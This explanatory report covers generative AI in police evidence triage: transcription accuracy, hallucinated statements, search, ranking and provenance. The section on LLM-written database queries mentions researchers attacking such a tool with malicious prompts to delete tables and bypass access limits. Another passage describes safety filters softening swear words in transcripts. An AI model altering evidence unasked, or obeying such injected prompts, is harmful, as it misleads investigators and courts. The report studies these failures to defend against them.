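# Generative AI for Gathering and Triaging Evidence in Police Investigations: What Is Automated and What Safeguards It Needs

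## How police handle evidence, and where generative AI comes in

In police investigations, generative AI means using large language models to transcribe, search, rank, link and summarise the material investigators collect, such as phone downloads, camera footage, witness statements and case records. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to instructions; many current models also accept images, audio or video. Police forces in Britain and the United States have adopted these tools mainly because investigations now collect more digital material than officers can read. But a ranking or summary influences which leads detectives pursue and which material they never see. How much this matters, and what safeguards it needs, depends on where in a case the output is used.

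### From material to trial

England and Wales share one justice system, separate from those of Scotland and Northern Ireland, and have 43 territorial police forces. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into eight stages: community policing and offender management, intelligence, investigation, the charging decision, trial or guilty plea, sentencing, prison and parole, and probation. Intelligence is information that police receive or collect to start or support an investigation. During the investigation, officers take witness statements, interview suspects and examine digital and forensic material.

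Much of this work is a search for leads, which are pieces of information that suggest a further investigative step and need not be admissible as evidence. For example, a nickname in a text message may send a detective to an address, and only what the detective finds there may ever reach a court. *Innovations in natural language processing*, an article in a British police science magazine, distinguishes digital forensics, which processes data to a standard that courts accept, from digital investigation, which works faster and produces leads. Search and linking tools mostly serve digital investigation, so their output can shape a case without anyone presenting it to a judge.

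During the inquiry, officers build a case file. They record witness statements on a form called the MG11 and summarise the whole case on another, the MG5. Police also hold relevant material that is not part of the prosecution case, known as unused material, and may have to disclose some of it to the defence. For less serious offences, the police can charge the suspect themselves or offer an alternative such as a caution, while the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides whether to charge more serious ones. Its lawyers first ask whether the admissible, reliable evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction, and then whether the public interest requires a prosecution.

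Every adult case starts in a magistrates' court, and over 90% of criminal cases finish there, before a district judge or lay magistrates who decide both law and fact. The more serious cases go to the Crown Court, where a jury decides the facts. According to official statistics that Calder and colleagues cite, 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases end in a guilty plea, so full trials are the exception in both. After a guilty plea, the prosecution can rely on the case summary at sentencing, so a mistake in the summary may reach the sentencing court without any witness having given evidence.

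The United States has thousands of separate police agencies, and fifty state justice systems alongside the federal one. Prosecutors, often locally elected district attorneys, usually decide whether to charge. The legal minimum for a charge is probable cause, a lower bar than a realistic prospect of conviction. Federal felony cases normally also need an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence in private. State rules on indictment vary. Most convictions follow a guilty plea, often after bargaining over the charge or the sentence. The prosecution's basic duty to disclose evidence favourable to the defence comes from the Constitution.

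### Why volume is the problem

An average fraud case in England and Wales contains over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an announcement of July 2026. Under the existing rules, which date from 1996, officers process every potentially relevant file by hand and write a summary of it. At a minute per document, one officer would need about forty years of full-time work on one such case, which shows why nobody proposes to solve the problem with more readers alone. However, the announcement argues for AI and gives no source for the 4 million figure, and fraud produces far more documents than most crime.

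Phones create a different kind of queue. *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics*, published by the police inspectorate HMICFRS in 2022, found over 25,000 devices waiting for examination, and the count probably missed some. An LLM does little to reduce this backlog because specialists must extract the data from a device before a model can read it. The inspectors blamed the backlog partly on weak management and poor understanding of digital forensics.

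Once police have extracted the data, they lack the time to read all of it. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* reported in January 2026 that nearly 70% of investigators surveyed by Cellebrite, a company that sells phone-extraction tools, said they could not review all the digital data in their cases. In the same article, the police chief of Anchorage, Alaska, said his department screens out some cases because it lacks the capacity to deal with them. Police were thus already practising evidence triage, which means deciding which items to examine first, later or not at all, so it would be wrong to judge an automated tool against a detective who reads everything.

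### What a language model does with case material

An LLM writes by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, given the text so far. That text includes the prompt, which is an instruction that an officer types or the developer builds into the tool, and any case material supplied with it. Because the LLM chooses words partly by chance, the same prompt and transcript can produce a different summary each time.

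A hallucination is model output that its source material does not support. Hertfordshire Constabulary encountered one during its trial of ADA, a tool that drafted witness statements from interviews. One draft contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described the woman during the interview. Witness statements often contain sentences like this, which is presumably why the model produced it and why a busy reader might overlook it.

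Developers often try to limit hallucination with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system first finds passages in a collection, such as all the statements in a case, and the model then answers from them, often with citations that an officer can open. Calder and colleagues think RAG improves accuracy but leaves some risk, because the search may miss the right document or the model may make a mistake when it writes the answer.

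Police data are usually spread across separate sources, such as phones, footage and case databases. A tool that searches a whole case therefore depends on aggregation, which means bringing this material into one searchable collection. Axios describes two American products that do this, Closure and Longeye. Investigators load jail calls, interviews and photographs into a single workspace, and the software transcribes the audio, labels the images and highlights text messages.

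Police used software to handle evidence long before LLMs. A keyword search returns files that contain a given string of characters. It misses slang and misspellings, but an officer can see why each result came up. Predictive policing software uses past records to estimate where crime will happen or who will offend again, and face recognition compares a face with stored images. Both raise their own disputes about surveillance and bias, and are a separate subject from reading and writing case material.

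*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI tools into analysis (classifying, matching, transcribing), synthesis (combining data to predict or profile) and generation (producing new content from a prompt). Face recognition counts as analysis and crime hot-spot prediction as synthesis, while summaries, draft interview questions and RAG answers count as generation. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) similarly lists the triage of digital evidence and the summarising of case files under information handling, separate from face recognition and number-plate reading.

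Any count of "generative" tools probably misses some LLMs. Taka and colleagues classify tools by what they do, not how they work, so they count transcription and translation as analysis even when an LLM performs them. Some products also use an LLM to correct the wording or speaker labels in transcripts made by ordinary speech recognition.

### The chain from recording to summary

Evidence typically passes through up to four automated steps. Conversion turns recordings, footage and phone data into searchable text. Search and ranking then take a detective's question or description and return the items that seem to match, best first. Linking connects people, events and cases that appear in different records. Summarising condenses the result into a few paragraphs, an answer to a question or a suggested lead. Few products cover every step. According to the outline of the College of Policing's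 *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026), most of the tools it covers process, link and organise data, and only some transcribe or translate.

The order matters because each step works on the output of the one before. Suppose a witness uses a local word for a drug and the transcription tool replaces it with a harmless word. A later search for drug references will miss the interview, the linking tool will have nothing to connect, and the summary will omit the point, even if all three work as designed. Calder and colleagues warn that the combined effect of chained tools may be hard to quantify, and that officers later in the process may not know the tools were chained. Their simplest example is an officer who puts a foreign-language account through Google Translate before an LLM drafts the statement.

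### Which tasks are already in trial

The same paper lists 15 policing tasks, excluding general office work, that forces could hand to LLM-based tools within about five years. According to the paper, many of these tasks are already at the proof-of-concept or trial stage, but it doesn't identify which ones. The mapping study by Taka and colleagues provides most of that missing information by naming seven generative tasks that usually feature in trials.

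| Task in Calder and colleagues' list | Stage of the case | Do Taka and colleagues report generative trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering officers' policy questions with RAG | Community policing | Tools exist, status unclear |
| Summarising documents | Intelligence | Yes |
| Summarising charts and other graphics | Intelligence | Not named |
| Summarising video | Intelligence | Not named |
| Searching video from a description | Intelligence | Not named |
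| Redacting text, images or video | Intelligence | Tools exist, status unclear |
| Transcribing interviews | Investigation | Yes |
| Translating interview transcripts | Investigation | Yes |
| Suggesting interview questions | Investigation | Yes |
| Drafting witness statements | Investigation | Yes |
| Generating key words | Investigation | Yes |
| Finding statements that corroborate each other | Investigation | Not named |
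| Finding elements of the offence that a statement leaves unaddressed | Investigation | Yes, in a similar form |
| Filling in risk assessments | Investigation | Not named |
| Writing the police report for the charging decision | Charging | Report-writing tools exist, status unclear |

"Not named" is weak evidence that no force has tried a task, because the researchers relied on public documents and 16 interviews, and the police officers they interviewed came from only seven forces. Still, most of the confirmed trials concern what witnesses said, where an officer who was in the room can notice a mistake. Less is documented about video search and corroboration, which direct investigators' attention within material that nobody may have reviewed.

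In December 2025 the mapping study counted 58 AI tools of all kinds across criminal justice in England and Wales. A third were deployed, 38% had been trialled, and 26% performed at least one generative task. Forty-three of the tools served the investigation stage, 13 of them with a generative function. Only two served the charging decision and one the trial. Taka and colleagues suggest that there may be fewer tools at these later stages because of greater caution near the formal decisions. That is plausible, but output from the investigation stage reaches prosecutors and courts in the case file, whether or not they use AI themselves.

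*The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), the project's fuller report, was published in June 2026 and drew on interviews with police, prosecutors, barristers, officials and suppliers. By then the map held 70 tools, of which 27 were live and about 34 in trial or pilot, according to Northumbria University, which led the work. *England and Wales*, an August 2026 analysis of the same map by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists 27 tools in trials and at least a dozen more under experiments or unknown uses. The two sources probably define "pilot" differently. Statewatch also reports that 28 of the 70 tools, or 40%, could generate content. The rise from 26% fits the growing interest in LLMs that the researchers heard about in interviews, though some of it may come from a more complete search. These figures count tools, not how many officers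 use each one or how often.

Policy in 2026 both promoted and restricted police use of AI. In June, the government announcement *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* promised pilots in up to ten forces to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, with extension to all forces in 2027. PoliceAI is a new national centre for AI in policing, and the government that launched it has since left office. Also in June, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that police in England and Wales had paused the use of AI in court statements because of doubts about accuracy. In October, Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) again described an instruction to pause some generative uses, including court statements. A tick in the trial column therefore doesn't guarantee that a force may use the tool today.

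### Two ways an error can matter

Calder and colleagues judge errors by their effect on a case. An error may let a case go forward when it should not, or stop one that should continue. The same kind of error can have either effect. If an LLM adds a detail to a witness statement in a weak case, the detail may lead to a charge. In a strong case, the defence may discover the added detail and use it to cast doubt on a truthful witness.

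Omissions can also help or harm a suspect. A missed message may end an inquiry into a real offender or lead to a lesser charge than the facts deserve. If the message supports a suspect's alibi, the case against the wrong person continues.

Some errors cause harm before any case reaches a court. In 2025 the authorities banned supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, based partly on intelligence from West Midlands Police. The intelligence referred to a match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. The chief constable later told a parliamentary committee that the false result came from Microsoft Copilot, an LLM assistant, and that the force had believed it came from a Google search.

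Calder and colleagues defend imperfect tools with the example of officers searching a huge body of footage for a person on a bicycle. The tool may miss relevant frames, but a manual search might take weeks and never happen, so finding some frames is better than finding none. This argument holds as long as nobody would have watched the footage. It weakens when a force uses the tool on an amount of material that officers used to go through themselves, because each miss is then a loss compared with the old practice. These misses are also hard to detect. A witness can read an invented sentence and object to it, but a missed message stays in the set-aside pile, the material that a tool ranks too low for anyone to read.

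## Turning recordings, footage and phone data into searchable text

Converting evidence into searchable text is the first automated step. An officer who reads the text may never play the recording, so conversion mistakes can go unnoticed. The mistakes differ by source, because different information is lost in converting speech, foreign languages, scanned pages, video and phone data.

### Speech recognition and its usual score

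Speech recognition turns an audio file into a transcript, usually with a time for each word or passage. Older systems used three components to match audio to speech sounds, sounds to spellings, and words to likely neighbouring words. Current systems combine these in one model trained on years' worth of recorded speech. Both kinds choose the most probable words for the sounds in the file, so a mistake often looks like ordinary English.

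The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A person writes a careful reference transcript, and the evaluator counts the words that the software replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) or added (insertions):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a suspect says "Um, I was, um, not at home, um, on Friday", which is ten words. A transcript that omits the three "ums" has three deletions and a WER of 30%. One that omits only "not" has one deletion and a WER of 10%, but it reverses the suspect's account.

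Some evaluators remove filler words before scoring. The first transcript then scores 0% and the second 14%, or one word in seven. This puts these two transcripts in the right order, but a missing "not" still counts no more than a missing "on". *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for speech recorded at a distance, cites earlier evidence that such clean-up choices alone can change which system ranks first.

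*Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, reports on a November 2025 workshop where police, officials, companies and academics tested LLM tools. One participant pointed out that errors in just 5% of a transcript could make the difference between a confession and something innocuous, while one that is 80% accurate might be missing only "ums and ahs". The report recommends that people review the errors by hand and give more weight to those that could affect an investigation.

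### Recorded interviews

A formal interview is the easiest material to transcribe because it usually takes place in a quiet room with a microphone nearby. Even so, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley's *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) found errors in around 10% of the transcript content under conditions at least as good. They used existing recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, who had worn microphones at the neck, and selected about five minutes of each man's speech with no other voice in it. They transcribed the speech with CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's widely used Whisper model. For comparison, the best system on a public leaderboard has a word error rate of roughly 5–12% on spontaneous speech and about 2% on text read aloud.

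Substitutions made up 59% of the 1,341 errors, and 88.5% of them lost the original meaning. About half of all substitutions made no sense in context, which gives a reader some warning. Another 26.5% were more troublesome because they made sense and sounded similar to what was said but had a different meaning. There were about 210 of these in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute. Many would be harmless in a criminal case, but in one transcript "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

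Names and pronouns caused particular trouble. The software transcribed "Bradford" correctly 12 times out of 16 and once wrote "Brazil", so an exact search for the city would have missed a quarter of the mentions. In 17 places it got a pronoun wrong in an otherwise correct passage. For example, it changed "both of us" to "both of you", which in a witness account would remove the speaker from the event.

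The software also dropped eleven seconds of speech, about 50 words, from one recording. The researchers could not make out the words in 69 passages, but the software still produced text for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. A human transcriber would normally write "inaudible", so that a detective knows to listen again.

Checking such a transcript against the audio is hard because reading the words first influences what a listener hears. Harrington and colleagues missed several errors in their own first rounds of correction, despite their phonetic training. In a related pilot, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong place names and pronouns. When the exact words matter, it would therefore be safer to have someone transcribe the passage before seeing the machine's version.

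Real interviews add difficulties that this experiment left out. A victim may whisper or cry, and an interpreter or solicitor may talk over the answer. Calder and colleagues warn that transcription tools may also be inaccurate for children, people with learning difficulties and speakers of English as a second language. Even a transcript with every word correct omits tone and hesitation, so "fine, take it" does not show whether the speaker agreed cheerfully or gave in.

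### Accents and dialects

Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than others. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft all had higher error rates for African American speakers than for white speakers. In a separate comparison from the Pacific Northwest, white American English had the lowest error rate, followed by African American English, Yakama English (spoken by members of a Native American people) and Chicano English. In another test, results were worst for women who spoke minority dialects.

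Newer speech recognition models have not consistently narrowed the performance gap between mainstream American English and minority accents. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites an evaluation that found this across eight datasets and 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. A force therefore can't assume that buying the latest version will solve the problem.

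British regional accents cause similar difficulty. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) classified more than 3,000 errors that a commercial system made with speakers from Tyneside. A related study of the same accent traced most errors to pronunciation, including vowel quality and the catch in the throat that often replaces a "t". A tool's vocabulary may also lack local slang, such as the word for a person's role in a gang.

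However, Axon, which makes the report-writing tool Draft One, says its studies found no statistically significant racial difference in the completeness, consistency or wording of the output. The Park Record could not find the detailed report that Axon had promised in 2024 (*Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software*, 2025). Axon's result also concerns only the finished output of one product, so it doesn't show that speech recognition performs equally well for every accent.

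### Body-worn video, police radio and jail calls

Body-worn cameras record wind, traffic, sirens and several people talking at once. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, tested a system built on a large Whisper model and counted 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions against a 484-word reference transcript. That is a word error rate of 32.4%, about three times the rate in the quiet-room experiment. The test used only eight public clips, including parliamentary debates and a television interview. The clips total 31 minutes and should contain far more than 484 words, so the score probably covers only part of the audio.

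Noise and overlapping voices probably explain more of the difference than distance does. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared clean recordings of 100 sentences with versions from a distant microphone. In a quiet room, the distant microphone raised error by less than 3 percentage points for several current systems, 4–6 for others and 8–10 for the worst two. Distance still matters on the street, where the camera sits on the officer's chest. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that police footage often captured the officer's voice more clearly than the civilian's, so a transcript may miss part of the civilian's answer.

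An officer who cleans up the sound of a recording before uploading it may make the transcript less accurate. Vishnoi and colleagues found that noise-removal software made audio clearer to people but consistently increased transcription errors, probably because it also removed details that the transcription model used. They therefore adjusted only the volume before transcription.

Very poor audio can also lead a model to invent speech. Earlier research documented this in Whisper models given damaged or silent recordings. The noisiest conditions in *FFASR* produced the same failure, with WERs above 100%, which are possible because inserted words count as errors. For example, if a model transcribes a five-word sentence correctly but adds ten invented words, the WER is 200%.

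Police vocabulary creates errors that are less random. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, tested three models on almost 26,000 human-transcribed recordings of Baltimore police radio. The best model had an average WER of 48%, while the other two, both newer, had 60% and 68%. The best model often missed "10", which begins codes such as "10-31" for a crime in progress, and "Adam", which stands for the letter A. Keyword counts from its transcripts would therefore be too low for some of the terms police use most.

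Molloy and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing a human-transcribed sample with the machine's version and adjusting the totals. The adjustment produced statistically valid estimates for 56.2% of the police keywords, up from 43.0% with machine transcripts alone. This helps someone estimate how often officers mention burglary, but not a detective looking for one particular call, because it corrects the totals without adding missing words to the transcripts.

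A more direct approach is to train a model on police audio. Senthil and Fokoué (2026), in *Enhancing Law-Enforcement Audio Transcription*, adapted a small Whisper model using body-camera videos and cut its WER from 62% to 37%. The original model transcribed "on North Ammon Road headed south" as "on Am south", while the adapted one kept the whole phrase. The test set had only six videos, and results varied widely by scene, from a WER of 38% for simple traffic stops to 79% for crashes. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how accurate the transcript of a serious incident will be.

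Jail calls fall between an interview and a street recording. The callers speak close to the handset, but ordinary phone lines remove the higher frequencies that help distinguish sounds such as "s" and "f". Callers who know the jail is recording them may also use nicknames and coded language. A correct transcript keeps those words, but a search for "money" won't find a call about "the groceries" unless a later tool links the two terms. None of these experiments included jail calls, so a force that buys software for them should test it on its own recordings.

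### Speaker labels and the Heber City case

A transcript of several people talking also needs speaker labels. The software divides the audio into stretches of speech, converts each stretch into numbers that describe the voice, and groups similar voices as "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. It then assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch overlaps it the longest. An officer must still establish who each speaker is.

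In the body-camera test, Vishnoi and colleagues measured a speaker-labelling error of 44.7%. Missed speech contributed 23.0 percentage points, noise treated as speech 14.0, and speech assigned to the wrong person 7.7. Yet about 90% of the transcribed words had the right speaker. This second figure looks much better partly because it excludes words that never reached the transcript. The system also assigns a word with no matching speaker to the nearest speaker, so a short "yes" from a person it failed to detect may appear under someone else's label.

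Background voices cause a related error. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported in December 2025 that AI software had written a report in which a Heber City officer turned into a frog. A sergeant explained that the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, a Disney film playing in the background. The software may well have transcribed the film correctly, in which case the WER would have been low despite the problem. But nothing marked the words as coming from a television, and the report-writing model described them as a real event.

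The details of the case are uncertain. The Park Record reported that Heber City's police chief told the city council the story in late October and said he had heard it from his son-in-law in the West Jordan police. In his version, the film was something like *Harry Potter*, and a magic book also granted wishes. Heber City's trial seems to have started in early November, so the original incident may have happened in West Jordan.

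Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making Utah Streets 'Safer'* blamed Draft One for the line about the frog, but FOX 13 News did not say which of the two products on trial had written it. Draft One uses only audio, so it would have had no picture of the television, while its competitor Code Four also uses the video. Draft One doesn't keep its original drafts, so the question is hard to settle now. The frog was an obvious mistake, but a line from a crime drama might have been mistaken for something a suspect said.

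### Swear words and automatic corrections

LLM developers train their models to avoid offensive output, and Calder and colleagues warn that these safety filters may remove a swear word from a transcript or soften it in a translation. The exact words can help prove a threat or an assault, or show how an officer spoke during an arrest. If a tool changes "I'll fucking kill you" to "I'll hurt you", a later reader may think the offence was less serious. Calder and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but a force could check by running recordings with known threats and insults through the tool.

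When an LLM corrects a speech recogniser's transcript, the result reads more smoothly but may be less accurate. Research that Calder and colleagues cite found that this step can increase errors when developers have not trained the LLM for the task. Suppose the recogniser writes "he had the gum in his pocket" and the LLM changes "gum" to "gun" because the conversation concerns a robbery. The suspect may have meant chewing gum. If the tool keeps the first transcript and highlights each change, an officer can listen to the recording and decide which word is correct.

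### Translation

Machine translation turns foreign-language text or speech into English. Many tools transcribe a voice message in its original language and then translate the transcript, so a transcription error can become a fluent but wrong English sentence. Idioms and dialect are a known weakness of LLM translation. The translation may also have to specify something the original left open, such as whether the speaker meant "he" or "she".

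An officer who reads only English can't catch these errors by comparing the two versions. Standard scores offer limited help. One common score, BLEU, mainly measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, and a close match can still get the crucial verb wrong.

According to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Heber City officers use body cameras that translate conversations aloud during traffic stops. The police chief said that investigations, interviews and complex events still need professional translators. In a large phone download, machine translation can help decide which messages to send to a professional first, but a threat mistranslated as a joke may never reach the translator.

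### Scanned files and video frames

Older case files often exist only on paper. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts an image of a page into text that officers can search. Faint carbon copies and handwriting cause errors, and an exact search will miss a phone number or registration plate with one wrong digit. The text may also lose the position of a marginal note or a line drawn between a name and an address. Ordinary OCR often leaves visible nonsense where it fails, but an LLM that reads the image may guess a plausible word, which makes a mistake harder to notice.

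Calder and colleagues describe a form of video captioning in which an LLM captions a series of frames from body-worn video and then estimates how important each frame is. If the software captions one frame every few seconds, it may miss a quick exchange of a package. Captions also leave out most of what is visible. If a frame is correctly captioned "A man stands beside a car", a search for the logo on his jacket will still fail. The model can also misjudge a frame's importance, for example when its training data predates a terrorist attack that makes an object in the footage significant.

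Some captions add an opinion about what happened. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend stating facts, such as that a suspect walked into a room at 5:03pm, rather than saying the suspect walked in "suspiciously". Workshop participants also preferred bullet points with times to a polished narrative, because readers tend to infer connections from a story. A defence lawyers' representative in Utah told The Park Record that software may also misinterpret facial expressions and body language, especially among minorities.

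### Phone extractions

A phone extraction contains databases, photographs, recordings and system files. Parsing software reads these and produces rows, each with fields such as the time, sender, recipient and text of a message. Usually, conventional software does this parsing and an LLM then works on the rows. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds of evidence investigators obtain from devices, including call logs, messages, location data, browsing history, financial records and file metadata, which describes when and how someone created or changed a file.

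Parsing avoids mishearing because the message is already text, but it can still lose context. A thumbs-up might answer a question or approve a plan, and if it is listed in a separate row, the reader may not be able to tell which. A voice note may appear only as a file name until someone transcribes it. If the parser doesn't support a new app, that app's messages may be missing, and a search for them will return nothing, just as it would if the phone held nothing relevant.

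Times need particular care because many phone databases store them as the number of seconds since a fixed date, which software must convert into a readable date and time in the correct time zone. During British summer time, a message sent at 12:30am on Saturday appears as 11:30pm on Friday in UTC, the international standard. If one tool displays UTC and another displays local time, the combined timeline can place a reply before the message it answers or make a true alibi look false.

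### Keeping a path back to the original

The original recording, page, video or phone extraction should remain the evidence, and the text should serve as an index to it. This requires provenance, meaning that each line of text has a reference precise enough for an officer, prosecutor or defence lawyer to open the right place in the original in seconds.

| Material | Searchable text | Reference that each line should carry |
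|---|---|---|
| Interview, call or body-camera audio | Words with speaker labels | Recording, start time and end time |
| Foreign-language message | Original text beside the English | Message record, or time in the voice note |
| Scanned paper | Recognised words | Scan file, page and position |
| Video | Captions | Video file and time of the frame |
| Phone extraction | Rows of messages, calls and locations | Source database, record number and time zone |

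The body-camera system that Vishnoi and colleagues tested stores a start time, an end time and a confidence score for every word, so software can link a passage of the transcript to the matching point in the recording. The times can be wrong, as Harrington and colleagues found with CrisperWhisper, so the link should open a few seconds before the passage. Investigators can also store a hash, a code calculated from a file's contents, and recalculate it later to check that nobody has altered the original.

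In Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), Longeye's chief executive similarly tells customers, "Don't bring the chatbot to court". He advises them to use it to find the relevant moment in the evidence and take that to court instead.

References work only for text that the software produced. The eleven seconds of audio that CrisperWhisper dropped have no line to click on, and neither does a message from an unsupported app. Tools should also list the files, pages and stretches of audio that they failed to convert, so that a detective who searches for a name and finds nothing knows which material the search didn't cover.

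## Searching and ranking the material

A searchable phone download may contain 100,000 messages, most of them about dinner, football and lifts home. *Detecting Relevant Information in High-Volume Chat Logs* (2023) notes that drug dealers commonly use one phone for both business and private life. Search software ranks the messages in a list, and a detective with two hours reads only the top of it. The software can rank them by matching words, comparing meanings or using an LLM to judge each passage, and each method misses different relevant material.

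### Expanded keywords and database queries

An LLM can suggest the slang and misspellings that a keyword search normally misses, along with synonyms and abbreviations. The officer types a few seed words, such as "invoice" and "commission", and deletes any bad suggestions that the model returns. Ordinary software then searches for every term on the expanded list.

In *LLM-based keyword augmentation for title-driven evidence selection*, Yoo and Jeong (2026) tested using a language model to expand lists of seed words for searching file names. The outside model received only the seed words and a non-sensitive description of the case, so no evidence left the investigators' systems. In a trial with 20 digital forensic investigators, the expanded lists improved detection, and the gain was statistically significant for junior staff. Senior staff probably already knew many of the added terms.

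The researchers also ran a benchmark of 1,500 file names, of which 500 were relevant. Most seized computers contain a far smaller share of relevant files, so false alarms would make up more of the results. The method also depends on files having meaningful names, since a photograph called "IMG_2041.jpg" matches no keyword even if its content is relevant.

Call logs, payments and location records sit in tables, which an LLM can help search by translating a plain question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. "Which numbers did this phone call most between 10pm and 2am?" becomes a query that selects calls by time, groups them by number and counts them. The database runs the query exactly as written, but the query may not match the question. If it selects calls after 22:00 and before 02:00 on the same date, no call can meet both conditions and the result is empty. A detective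 might conclude that the phone made no calls during those hours.

Unlike an LLM's judgement about a message, a query is a short text that an analyst can check and rerun with the same result. But having an LLM write queries also creates a security risk. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chernyshev and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to build a tool that turns questions into SQL queries, then attacked it with malicious prompts, including attempts to delete tables and get around access limits. A police tool should therefore work on a copy of the data, with read-only access.

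### Searching by meaning

Vector search finds passages that resemble a query even when they share no words with it. The software first splits the text into passages, often called chunks, which might be single messages, short exchanges or a few hundred words of a document. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more. Its training has taught it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. When the detective types a query, the same model turns that into a vector too, and the software compares it with every stored passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

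cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and |a| is the length of vector a. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each and the query was (3, 4). A passage with the vector (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while one with (4, −3) would score 0. The software sorts the passages by score and returns the top k, where k is a small number.

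A vector search for "money owed for cannabis" can find "you still haven't sorted me out for that green". Short messages are harder to match because they can be ambiguous: "yeah same place" could refer to a drug deal or a haircut appointment. Important lines in long passages are easy to miss because a single line has little effect on the vector for a whole page of chatter. Vector search is also poor at distinguishing similar number plates or amounts of money, so many tools run a keyword search alongside it.

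The software returns a fixed number of passages, k, even if none is relevant or more than k are. If 500 messages matter and a RAG system passes the 20 highest-ranked to the LLM that writes the answer, the LLM receives at most 4% of the relevant messages.

A tool can restore some of the lost context by adding the messages around each result. In *DF-graph*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a system that finds the messages most similar to a question, then adds nearby replies and other messages from the same speaker. They tested it with 35 questions about matters such as motive and concealment. The data included five anonymised real cases and a version of *Crime and Punishment* rewritten as chat messages. The system's answers matched the correct ones 57.2% of the time, compared with 40.5% for plain vector search and 21.0% for GPT-4o given only 35 messages.

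Neighbouring messages probably explain part of this gain, but the two search systems also used different embedding models. The scores are also oddly low for what were supposedly yes-or-no answers, where random guessing would average 50%, so many answers may have contained no clear yes or no. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that context helps, but it is a poor guide to how often such a tool would be right in a live case.

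### Having an LLM judge each passage

A passage can resemble a query without mattering to the case, so a tool can give an LLM each passage and a description of what the police want, and have it return a yes-or-no label or a score. The tool then shows the detective the passages labelled "yes", or sorts them all by score. This takes much more computing than vector search, so developers often run a less demanding search first and give the LLM only the results.

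In a 2025 study, Kim, Lee and colleagues at the Korean National Police Agency tested generative AI models on over 140,000 messages from phones seized in drug investigations. South Korean police have 36 hours to apply for an arrest warrant, which leaves little time to read messages. According to Yin and colleagues, the researchers replaced personal details and selected messages that contained keywords such as "drugs". They included about 40 lines of conversation before and after each match so that the models could distinguish a drug deal from a figurative use of the same words.

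GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 then read each extract, with the speaker's label attached to every message. The prompt told them to act as a forensic expert and decide whether the exchange concerned criminal activity, and each model answered yes or no. The instructions came both before and after the messages because models, Gemini in particular, sometimes failed to follow instructions placed before a long text.

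GPT-4o had the highest recall of the three models, meaning it found the largest share of the relevant material. It also had the highest F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are relevant. A system combining all three models had the best precision and "minimal hallucination". *Innovations in natural language processing* reports these results without percentages, so readers can't tell how many messages the systems missed or how often they invented something.

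Combining models can raise or lower recall, depending on the voting rule. Suppose each of three models finds 90% of the relevant messages and their misses are unrelated. If the tool flags a message only when all three models mark it as relevant, it finds about 73% of the relevant messages. If it flags a message when any one model does, it finds 99.9% but also includes every model's false alarms. Real models tend to miss some of the same messages, which narrows this difference. For leads that an officer will check, flagging on a single model's vote usually makes more sense.

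The keyword filter is a more serious weakness of the Korean design. If two dealers call their product "tickets" and never use a word on the list, their conversation does not reach any of the models, so better LLMs would not fix this.

### What newer models find, and what they refuse to read

All three models in the Korean study date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older GPT-4. Of 5,895 tweets containing "smack", only 28 referred to heroin or another opioid. GPT-5 and Claude each found 25 of these and Gemini found 27, but Gemini flagged 72 tweets in total, compared with 30 for GPT-5. The tweets were public, so the results may not apply to private messages between criminals.

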